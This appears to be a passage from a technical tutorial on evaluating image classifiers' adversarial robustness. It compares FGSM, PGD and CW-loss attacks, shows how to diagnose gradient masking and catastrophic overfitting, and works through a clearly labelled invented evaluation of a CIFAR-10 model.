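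Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, describe a case in which PGD's steps were too short and it reduced accuracy less than FGSM did. They attacked small neural networks that detect phishing links and network intrusions, using numerical features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3, accuracy on the phishing data was 61.0 per cent under FGSM and 72.5 per cent under PGD. On the intrusion data it was 69.2 and 73.3 per cent.

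PGD should have been a stronger attack than FGSM, but it took only ten steps of 0.01. Starting from the original input, it could therefore change a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, while FGSM always uses the full budget. Rajhans and Khawarev varied the step size and concluded that this setting had caused the anomaly.

Mądry and colleagues do not always take enough steps to cross the full range of permitted values. Their shorter attack on CIFAR-10 takes seven steps of 2/255, a total of 14/255, while the range for most pixels is 16/255 wide. Their longer attack takes 20 steps of the same size and can easily cross it. On MNIST, they take 40 steps of 0.01 under a budget of 0.3. These steps total 0.4, which is too little to cross a range of 0.6, but a pure black or pure white pixel can only move in one direction, so 30 steps are enough to cross its range.

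Carlini and colleagues note that the number of steps an attack needs is roughly inversely proportional to the step size. A larger step reaches further but can jump over a narrow region of errors, as in the example above, so an intermediate size usually works best. Carmon and colleagues tried 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 on their CIFAR-10 model, with five restarts, and 0.01 gave the strongest attack for every number of steps. That is about a third of a budget of 8/255. They tuned the step size again for each of the other budgets they tested, because a smaller budget usually needs smaller steps.

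A step size that shrinks during the run combines the advantages of large and small steps. In the example, if the first step is 0.8 and the second is 0.08, $d$ goes from 0 to 0.8 and then back to 0.72, where the model is wrong. Gowal and colleagues found that such a schedule can also reduce the effect of gradient masking without many more steps.

They found that the most popular settings, sign steps on cross-entropy with a fixed size of about $\epsilon/10$, often give reasonable results. But over a year of testing on four datasets, these settings were never the best choice for any model.

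### Restarts

More steps extend one search, while a restart begins another from somewhere else. If a single run breaks a particular image with probability $p$, then $R$ independent runs break it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^R$$

For an image with $p = 0.05$, one run will probably fail, but at least one run succeeds 64 per cent of the time with 20 runs and 92 per cent of the time with 50. Restarts matter most for images like this one, and add nothing when every run succeeds or none can.

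Each restart needs a different random starting point. On a deterministic model, a restart with no random start or with a reused random seed repeats the first run exactly. An evaluator can save a lot of computation by dropping images from later restarts once the attack has succeeded on them.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives an example in which restarts apparently lowered accuracy much more than extra steps did. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 per cent. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9 per cent. That last figure comes from only 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points, and part of the gap could be due to the choice of images.

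Gowal and colleagues know of no general rule for dividing limited computation between steps and restarts. They suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts. Their results include two attacks that each compute 1,000 gradients per image on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on ordinary and attacked images. One run of 1,000 sign steps on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 56.53 per cent, while their tuned attack, with 20 starts of 50 steps each, reduced it to 54.05 per cent. They also chose the tuned attack's settings for this network, so restarts alone may not explain the difference.

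### Sign steps or Adam

Sign steps ignore the size of each gradient entry. Adam instead keeps running averages of each entry and of its square, and uses them to set a separate step for each pixel value. The steps stay close to full size while an entry keeps the same sign. If the sign alternates, the entry's average shrinks and so do the steps, which damps the kind of swinging seen in the example.

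Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size. Sign steps were sometimes more efficient, for instance on models with saturating activations such as sigmoids. They usually start with Adam on the plain margin and a step size of 0.1, which they divide by ten halfway through the run and again after three quarters. They stress that these values need tuning for each model.

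The initial step size of 0.1 is larger than the whole budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Adam's first step is almost the same as a sign step, so it moves nearly every pixel value past the limit, and the projection brings it back to the edge. The run therefore begins by trying corners of the permitted set, much as FGSM does, and makes finer adjustments only when the step size falls to 0.01 and then 0.001.

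Carlini and Wagner warned that clipping after every step can disturb an optimiser with momentum, such as Adam. Gowal and colleagues project after every Adam step and still prefer Adam, so the problem seems minor in practice. The code should reset Adam's running averages at each restart. Otherwise, gradients from the end of the old run affect the first steps of the new one.

### Checking that the attack has converged

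An attack has converged when further computation no longer lowers the classifier's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps makes little difference.

With a fixed step size, a single long run gives the whole curve of accuracy against number of steps. The code records the step at which the model first misclassifies each image, and the accuracy after 40 steps, for example, is the share of images with no error by step 40. If the step-size schedule depends on the length of the run, each length needs a separate run.

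Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, report such a check. Their method, also called MemLoss, reuses adversarial examples from earlier rounds of training. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with PGD at a budget of 8/255, first adding steps and then adding starts:

| Steps (one start) | Accuracy | Starts (40 steps each) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23% | 1 | 52.23% |
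| 200 | 52.13% | 5 | 51.94% |
| 500 | 52.10% | 10 | 51.86% |
| 1,000 | 52.10% | 20 | 51.82% |

Going from 40 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by 0.13 points, or 13 images if the evaluation used the whole test set. Twenty starts of 40 steps took less computation than one run of 1,000 steps and lowered accuracy by 0.41 points. The search has clearly converged in the number of steps and nearly converged in the number of restarts.

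Mahdi and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is close to its full strength and that the network does not mask its gradients. The first conclusion is sound for this attack, but the check cannot show whether a different loss would find more errors. In their main results, for a network trained the same way for longer, the CW loss did find more. PGD on cross-entropy, with 40 steps and five restarts, left an accuracy of 52.97 per cent, while 40 steps on the CW loss left 50.89 per cent.

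A flat curve can also mean that the attack never made any progress. The failed attack in the SecML-Torch tutorial, where the cross-entropy gradient had vanished, would have passed a doubling test. The tutorial detects the problem by recording the loss and the size of the gradient at every step. When an attack is working, the loss changes quickly at first and then levels off, but when there is no gradient, the loss is flat from the beginning.

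Loss curves are less useful for judging robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used 20-step PGD, with a step size of a quarter of the budget, to attack small networks trained to recognise clothing, and recorded every step. The loss levelled off before the last step. Two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8 and 68 per cent.

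The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks had accuracies of 73 and 75 per cent, so one would expect similar curves.

The same study also plots the step at which each image first fails, which is more useful for checking convergence. If many images fail in the last few steps, the run was too short. The code should record images that never fail separately, since counting them under the final step makes them look like late failures. One of the study's plots has a spike at the final step, which the study links to images that never failed.

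Restarts can reveal more errors even when the loss curve has levelled off. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, but their final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. Even so, 20 restarts lowered the accuracy of their MNIST network by almost three percentage points. If an image's final losses are close to the level at which the model misclassifies it, small differences between runs determine whether it counts as robust.

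### How much the loss matters

A comparison between an FGSM row and a "CW" row changes two things at once, the loss and the number of steps. The public challenges that Mądry and colleagues ran make it possible to separate them. After the transfer contests ended, they released the secret networks and opened white-box leaderboards, which they seeded with results for both losses. The table sets the CIFAR-10 results beside the MNIST results given earlier:

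| Attack | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, CW loss | MNIST, cross-entropy | MNIST, CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.55% | 54.92% | 96.36% | 96.40% |
| PGD, one start (20 steps on CIFAR-10, 100 on MNIST) | 47.04% | 47.76% | 92.52% | 93.04% |
| PGD with restarts (10 on CIFAR-10, 50 on MNIST) | 45.21% | no entry | 89.62% | 89.71% |

As on MNIST, taking many steps instead of one lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points, 8.5 with cross-entropy and 7.2 with the CW loss. With cross-entropy, ten restarts lowered it by another 1.8 points. Changing the loss never changed accuracy by more than 0.72 points, and on CIFAR-10 the CW loss lowered accuracy slightly more than cross-entropy with FGSM but slightly less with PGD.

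On these adversarially trained networks, then, the number of steps and restarts mattered, but the choice of loss made little difference. Later results on the MNIST leaderboard fit this. The best submitted attack reduced accuracy to 88.00 per cent, 1.62 points below the entry with 50 restarts. Gowal and colleagues closed most of that gap with ordinary PGD. They reduced accuracy to 89.03 per cent by tuning the settings while keeping 100 steps and 50 restarts, and to 88.21 per cent with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts.

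That last improvement required up to 1.8 million gradients per image instead of 5,000. On the CIFAR-10 network, tuning made almost no difference at 20 steps and 10 restarts (45.18 per cent instead of 45.21). Using 1,000 steps with 180 restarts reached 44.51 per cent.

The white-box rows in Mądry and colleagues' paper show the same pattern, though the reader has to choose the rows carefully:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
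|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 7 | 1 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 20 | 1 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD on the CW loss | 30 | 1 | – | 46.8% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD on the CW loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% | – |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | – |

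The fair comparison on MNIST is between the two attacks with 40 steps and one start, where the CW loss left accuracy 0.8 points higher than cross-entropy did. The 4.7-point gap between the CW attack and the strongest PGD attack is not good evidence that the CW loss is much weaker, because the PGD attack computed 2,000 gradients per image and the CW attack computed 40. On CIFAR-10, the CW attack had ten more steps than the longest cross-entropy attack and still left accuracy one point higher.

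Mądry and colleagues trained these networks in 2017 on examples from PGD with cross-entropy. The result does not hold for every later training method. Mahdi and colleagues tested several of these methods on CIFAR-10. In the table, MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

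| Training method | PGD on cross-entropy, 40 steps, 5 restarts | PGD on the CW loss, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.17% | 48.36% | 45.83% |
| TRADES | 51.72% | 49.90% | 48.84% |
| MART | 52.71% | 48.84% | 47.22% |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97% | 50.89% | 49.79% |

With standard adversarial training, the two losses again differ by only 0.2 points. On the other three networks, the CW loss finds 1.8 to 3.9 points more errors, even though Mahdi and colleagues mention no restarts for it. MART is more robust than TRADES when judged by cross-entropy alone, but the CW loss and AutoAttack both reverse that order. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can run both losses and combine the results image by image, which takes about twice the computation of running one.

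## Reading the two results together

Running FGSM and PGD-CW (projected gradient descent on the CW loss) at the same budget gives an evaluator two upper bounds on robust accuracy. The figure to report is the share of images that survived both attacks. Comparing the two scores helps show whether a better attack would lower that figure. Some of the experiments below ran PGD on cross-entropy instead, but a score near zero means the same with either loss.

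### Both scores near zero

A classifier that fails under both attacks is not robust at the perturbation budget tested, and no later attack can change this. It most likely has no defence.

A faulty test can give the same result, for instance if epsilon is in the wrong units. The evaluator can check for this by moving every pixel value up or down by epsilon at random. The effects of these random changes mostly cancel out, so an undefended network should keep most of its ordinary accuracy at 8/255. If accuracy collapses under random noise too, the fault probably lies in the scale, the preprocessing or an epsilon large enough to obscure the image. Once the result is confirmed, lowering epsilon or running a minimum-distance attack shows how small a change is enough to cause misclassification.

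An undefended network can keep its accuracy well above zero under FGSM on large images, as the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues tested did. Moderate accuracy under FGSM and near-zero accuracy under PGD-CW are therefore not evidence of a defence. Running both attacks on an undefended network with the same architecture provides a baseline for comparison.

### FGSM moderately above PGD-CW

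Networks trained on PGD examples usually give this result. For Mądry and colleagues' networks, accuracy under the two attacks differed by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less than two on MNIST.

FGSM is exact only for a linear loss, so a gap between the two results suggests that the loss curves within the perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the gap between FGSM and PGD on a CIFAR-10 network during training. While the network was still robust, its average loss under PGD was at most 5 per cent above its average loss under FGSM, and the two accuracies were only a few points apart.

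Even when the gap between the FGSM and PGD-CW scores is moderate, both could be far above the model's true robust accuracy. The next tests are to run PGD-CW with more steps, with more restarts and with cross-entropy loss, and to run an attack that does not use gradients. If none of these lowers accuracy much, the most plausible explanation is that the model is partially robust. There is no agreed threshold for a "moderate" gap, but a gap much wider than those of similar adversarially trained networks is a reason to suspect that the model has overfitted to FGSM.

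### FGSM high and PGD-CW near zero

The PGD-CW score shows that the model is not robust, provided the attacked images are valid and within the budget. The most common explanation for the high FGSM score is that the model was trained on one-step attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images shifted one step towards the least likely class. Both networks in the table classify about 78 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

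| Attack at 16/255 | Undefended network | Network trained on one-step images |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training raised accuracy under the one-step attack by 44 points but barely improved it under the iterative attacks. The last row also shows that an iterative attack can be weak, since even the undefended network still classified about a quarter of the images correctly under it.

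The label leaking described earlier can make accuracy under FGSM higher than accuracy on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the correct label but misclassifies one made without it.

Their best evidence is a comparison of training methods, tested with FGSM at 8/255. A network with no adversarial training scored 37.9 per cent, and one trained on FGSM with the correct label scored 85.3 per cent. Replacing the correct label with the predicted label in the training attack removed nearly all of this apparent gain, leaving a score of 40.9 per cent. Leaked labels cannot explain all of the gain, though, because networks trained on steps towards the least likely class or a random class, which do not use the correct label, scored about 76 per cent.

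Leaking can also occur without raising accuracy above its usual level. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST classifier from Goodfellow's original work and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaking because FGSM caused more than 79 errors.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack isn't given the correct labels. It instead treats the effect as a natural result of adversarial training, after which a small step along the gradient can lower the loss rather than raise it. Finding the effect without correct labels does not rule out Kurakin and colleagues' explanation, since an attack that uses the predicted label can happen to correct a misclassified image. Under either explanation, an FGSM score above ordinary accuracy reflects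 a defect in the attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappears under iterative attacks.

**Gradient masking.** Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how training on a one-step attack can go wrong. Such training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\; x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\; y)\big]$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice because they determine both the model's answer and the change that FGSM computes. Training can therefore lower this loss without making the model robust, by reshaping the loss near each image until FGSM's gradient no longer leads to a change that fools the model.

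Tramèr and colleagues examined the network trained on one-step adversarial examples in Kurakin's work and found that its loss surface is curved. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Attack at 16/256 | Undefended network | Network trained on one-step images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One gradient step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
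| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| One gradient step computed on another undefended network | 56.2% | 63.7% |

On the adversarially trained network, a random half-step followed by a gradient half-step caused more errors than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image gave a worse first step than a random direction. Images computed on another network also caused more errors than the white-box step. Both comparisons had the opposite result on the undefended network.

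The gradient had not vanished on the trained network, where its average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 on the undefended one. The trained network would therefore pass a check for zero gradients, which would catch defensive distillation.

Two tests that take little compute follow from the table, FGSM with a random start and FGSM computed on an undefended network. The size of the accuracy drop matters, because the random half-step lowered accuracy by 10 points even on the undefended network, compared with 38 points on the trained one.

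Training on FGSM with a random half-step did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and its accuracy was above 90 per cent under the attack used in training but 18 per cent under 20 steps of PGD.

This pattern can have causes other than one-step training. The cross-entropy gradient that FGSM uses may have been zero where the CW loss gradient was not. If so, a single step on the CW loss will usually lower the score. PGD-CW may also have exceeded the perturbation limit because the projection step was skipped. Checking the largest pixel change will show whether it did.

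### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can switch from real robustness to masking in the middle of training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. Within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), a reasonably robust network drops to zero accuracy under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded such a collapse at around epoch 23 while training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images at 8/255.

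| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An evaluator who ran only FGSM would conclude that robustness had doubled. Wong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show that ordinary accuracy would not reveal the mistake either. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts.

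| Training attack at 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by showing the network more varied perturbations, including changes smaller than the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network on PGD examples with every pixel change enlarged to the full budget. The network scored 50.64 per cent under PGD, against 50.48 per cent with ordinary PGD training, so the variety was not needed.

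They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When they stopped training early in both cases, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well as FGSM with one, at 45.35 against 45.60 per cent.

The random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a delay from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start failed completely at a budget of 10/255.

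Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes poorly aligned gradients. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. They also saw networks collapse when training with two-step PGD, though at larger budgets than with FGSM. An evaluator therefore can't rule out catastrophic overfitting just because the defender used more than one step.

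Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger in the input. They report that the collapse involves universal triggers that distinguish one class from another. This resembles label leaking, where FGSM's pattern reveals the class. A 2025 method cited in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) is consistent with this idea, since it tries to prevent the collapse by eliminating label information. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to a drift in the network's weights that does not show up in the training loss. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) focuses on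 controlling error amplification.

The collapse is easier to detect than to explain. Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. Someone who has only the finished model can run PGD on it. Wong and colleagues also found that, after a collapse, PGD's changes tend to lie well inside the budget instead of at its edge. FGSM may therefore find errors at a smaller epsilon that it misses at the full one.

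### PGD-CW accuracy above FGSM accuracy

PGD-CW should break at least as many images as FGSM, though the random start can cause a difference of a few images. If FGSM breaks many images that PGD-CW does not, the longer search has failed because of either a bug or gradient masking.

Looking for a bug first is quickest. The step size may be too small for the attack to reach the edge of the budget, as in the phishing-detection test described earlier. The code may have the wrong sign on the loss, or it may score only the last image of a run even though the classifier had already misclassified earlier ones. Running the same code on an undefended copy of the model distinguishes a bug from a problem with the defended model. If PGD-CW does better than FGSM on that copy, the code probably works and the defended model is the likely problem.

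Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative attack.
- A black-box attack, such as a transfer attack, does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
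- A much larger budget does not produce many more errors.

In each case, an attack has done worse than something it should easily match. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if only the black-box attack succeeds, the white-box attacker searched badly.

Athalye and colleagues applied this to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design masks the gradient. Some designs include operations with no usable derivative, some add randomness, and some chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, leaving five with an accuracy of 5 per cent or less and a sixth with 9 per cent.

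The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training kept only 15 per cent at half that budget, which shows that a model can have useful gradients and still not be robust.

Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that evaluators have still come to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise and concluded that passing all five checks is not conclusive.

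Researchers still use these checks. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested a small quantum classifier by comparing PGD with random perturbations and with an attack that estimates gradients by random probing, and also tried a larger perturbation budget. It checked only one example per condition, which is too few to rule out gradient masking on the rest.

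### Both scores high

High scores against both attacks are not enough to tell whether the model is robust, its gradients point both attacks in the wrong direction, or a bug has disabled both.

Some classifiers are truly robust. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on FGSM with a random start and found 97.53 per cent accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1. They then proved with an exact solver that the true accuracy at that budget was 96.8 per cent. At a budget of 0.3 the solver could not finish in a reasonable time, and for the same reason they could not verify networks on larger datasets.

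When no proof is available, the most useful next test is to raise epsilon until the attack has to succeed. At an epsilon of 0.5, every image can become the same grey square, so robust accuracy is at most 10 per cent with ten equally common classes. At an epsilon of 1 (255/255), the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy is exactly zero for any model that gives at least two different answers. If PGD-CW still leaves some images correctly classified at that epsilon, the attack has failed.

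The step size has to grow with the budget, since 20 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by only 40/255.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found such a failure in undefended networks. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot, a two-class task with images of 40 by 50 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, a ResNet-20 trained on real bubbles and artificial borderline marks, under attacks on 1,000 images. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

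| Budget | FGSM, cross-entropy | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 66.8% | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 48.0% | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

No attack using cross-entropy reduced accuracy to zero, even when it could change the image completely. APGD did so at the smallest budget when the loss was the difference between the two logits. For two classes, this loss is the plain margin, or the CW loss without a floor.

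Mahmood and colleagues attribute the failure to the rounding problem described earlier, which reduces the cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network to zero. In a separate test of this network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for 179 of 1,000 bubble images (17.9 per cent). This is close to the 16.6 per cent that survived PGD at every budget, which suggests that the survivors were largely images PGD never changed.

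An attack that fails the large-budget test is unreliable, but its failure does not show that the model is weak at the small budget. The same architecture trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles kept 100 per cent accuracy under PGD and APGD on cross-entropy at every budget, including 255/255. Changing the loss reduced accuracy to zero at 255/255, but still produced no errors at 8/255 and left accuracy at 99.5 per cent at 16/255. FGSM also reduced accuracy to zero at 255/255, while PGD left it at 100 per cent, an extreme case of a one-step attack doing better than an iterative one.

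Passing the test is weak evidence that the attack is reliable at small epsilons. Errors are so plentiful at an epsilon of 1 that a crude search may find them, but the same search may miss rare errors at 8/255. An evaluator should therefore also try transfer attacks, random sampling and gradient-free attacks.

### Patterns and next tests

| Result | Most likely reading | Other causes to exclude | Next test |
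|---|---|---|---|
| Both near zero | No effective defence | Wrong units; excessive budget | Random signs of the same size, then smaller budgets |
| FGSM moderately above PGD-CW | Adversarial training with partial robustness | Search too short; masking on some images | More steps and restarts; cross-entropy; a gradient-free attack |
| FGSM high, PGD-CW near zero | Model has fitted the one-step attack | Zero gradient in FGSM; PGD outside the budget; large images on an undefended model | FGSM from a random start and from another model; check the largest pixel change |
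| PGD-CW clearly above FGSM | Bug or gradient masking | Random variation of a few images | Same code on an undefended copy, then the five signs |
| Both high | Undecided | Masking in both attacks; a disabled attack; real robustness | Budget of 255/255, then transfer and gradient-free attacks |

### An invented evaluation

The figures below are invented. They describe a defended CIFAR-10 classifier tested on 1,000 images. Every attack except the one in line 7 has a budget of 8/255.

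| Line | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No attack | 86.0% |
| 2 | FGSM | 74.0% |
| 3 | PGD-CW, 20 steps of 2/255, one start | 52.0% |
| 4 | PGD-CW, the same run continued to 200 steps | 51.7% |
| 5 | FGSM with a random start | 55.0% |
| 6 | FGSM computed on an undefended network | 49.0% |
| 7 | PGD-CW at 255/255, 100 steps of 0.05 | 18.0% |
| 8 | Images that survived every attack in lines 2 to 6 | 41.0% |

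**Lines 1 and 2.** FGSM costs the model only 12 points. On its own, this is weak evidence of robustness.

In line 3, the classifier's accuracy is 22 points lower under PGD-CW than under FGSM, more than twice the gap for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The defence may be partly fitted to one-step attacks such as FGSM.

In line 4, another 180 steps make the classifier misclassify only three more images. The search has nearly stopped finding errors, either because few remain or because it is stuck.

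In line 5, a random start makes FGSM 19 points stronger, although it would weaken the attack on a linear model, so the gradient at the original image is probably misleading.

In **line 6**, an attack that never used this model's gradients breaks more images than PGD-CW, which did use them. This is the second sign of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list, and it makes masking the leading explanation.

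In line 7, the attacker may replace each image with any other, and 100 steps of 0.05 are enough to cross the whole pixel range, yet the model still classifies 180 images correctly. PGD-CW is therefore failing on this model, and its score in line 3 is not a valid estimate of robustness.

Line 8 combines the five attacks at 8/255. Of the 1,000 images, 590 are either already misclassified or broken by at least one attack, so robust accuracy on this sample is at most 41.0 per cent. A paper that reported line 3 as its result would overstate robust accuracy by at least 11 points. The remaining 410 images are the ones on which to try other attacks, and none of them has yet been proven robust.

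## Where PGD on the CW loss fails and what to run next

To find out how many of the 410 surviving images in the invented evaluation are really robust, the evaluator needs attacks that can succeed where PGD-CW gets stuck. Researchers know several reasons for this and have remedies for most of them.

### A wrong class that is out of reach

PGD on the untargeted CW loss always pushes the input toward the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. That class's logit may never exceed the correct class's within the perturbation budget, even when another class's could.

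Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. Let class 0 be correct, and let $d$ be the attacker's change as a fraction of the budget, between −1 and 1. With invented numbers, the other two classes might compare with class 0 as follows:

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.4d, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.7d$$

If a run starts at a positive $d$, class 1 is ahead of class 2, and PGD-CW increases $d$ to its limit of 1. Class 1 is still 0.1 behind class 0 there, so the run fails however many steps it takes. If the run starts at a negative $d$, class 2 is ahead of class 1, and PGD-CW moves to −1, where class 2 beats class 0 by 0.2. Half of random starts fail, so at least one of two starts succeeds 75 per cent of the time. In a harder variant, the class that can beat class 0 is ahead of the other class in only a small part of the range, and at least one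 of two starts succeeds only 25 per cent of the time.

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, gives every wrong class $t$ its own run, in which the attacker minimises

$$z_y - z_t$$

In the example, the run targeting class 1 fails, but the run targeting class 2 succeeds from any starting point, so two runs are always enough. The target class only has to score higher than the correct class, because any wrong answer counts.

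The same argument applies to a linear model with any number of inputs. Each difference $z_y - z_t$ is a linear function of the image, and gradient descent on a linear function reaches the minimum over the permitted set from any starting point in it. The margin is the smallest of these differences, so it can have several separate local minima. For a model with $C$ classes that is linear throughout the permitted set, $C-1$ runs of MultiTargeted are guaranteed to find the best attack. PGD on the margin or on cross-entropy is not.

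To measure how often this matters, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Ordinary PGD with two starts found an error in 96.16 per cent of the cases where one existed. The figure was 100 per cent when a perturbation could produce either wrong class and 92.39 per cent when it could produce only one. Perturbations can usually produce fewer wrong classes on a more robust model, so ordinary PGD misses errors more often on the models that evaluators most want to test.

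On real networks, the improvement depends on how close to linear the network is around each image. In the table, the combined attack alternates between MultiTargeted's losses and the ordinary margin loss.

| Network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Combined | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 180,000 (combined: 200,000) |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 180,000 (combined: 200,000) |
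| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 1.8 million (combined: 2 million) |

MultiTargeted is stronger on both CIFAR-10 networks and slightly weaker on the MNIST one. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is highly nonlinear around its images, so many starts on a single loss work better there than a few starts on each of nine losses.

The gaps are small, but MultiTargeted can change which of two models looks better. Gowal and colleagues attacked two ImageNet networks at 16/255, one with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features. The network with these layers looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

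Targeted attacks, which need a chosen class to score higher than all the others, have a related problem. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) show a CIFAR-10 image on which two other classes alternated as the highest-scoring class. The CW loss lowered whichever was highest, the other then became highest, and the target never did. They looked for similar behaviour in 512 images on each of two defended networks. For 226 images on one network and 265 on the other, the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times at some budget.

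Their minimal-difference loss lowers all the leading classes at once:

$$\sum_i \max(z_i + \delta - z_t,\; 0)$$

Here $\delta = 10^{-15}$ keeps the loss positive when two logits are equal. Suppose the target has a logit of 1 and three other classes have logits of 3, 2.9 and −1. The CW loss is 2, and its gradient involves only the target and the class with logit 3. The minimal-difference loss is 2 + 1.9 = 3.9, and its gradient pushes down both logits that are higher than the target's. The class with logit −1 doesn't contribute.

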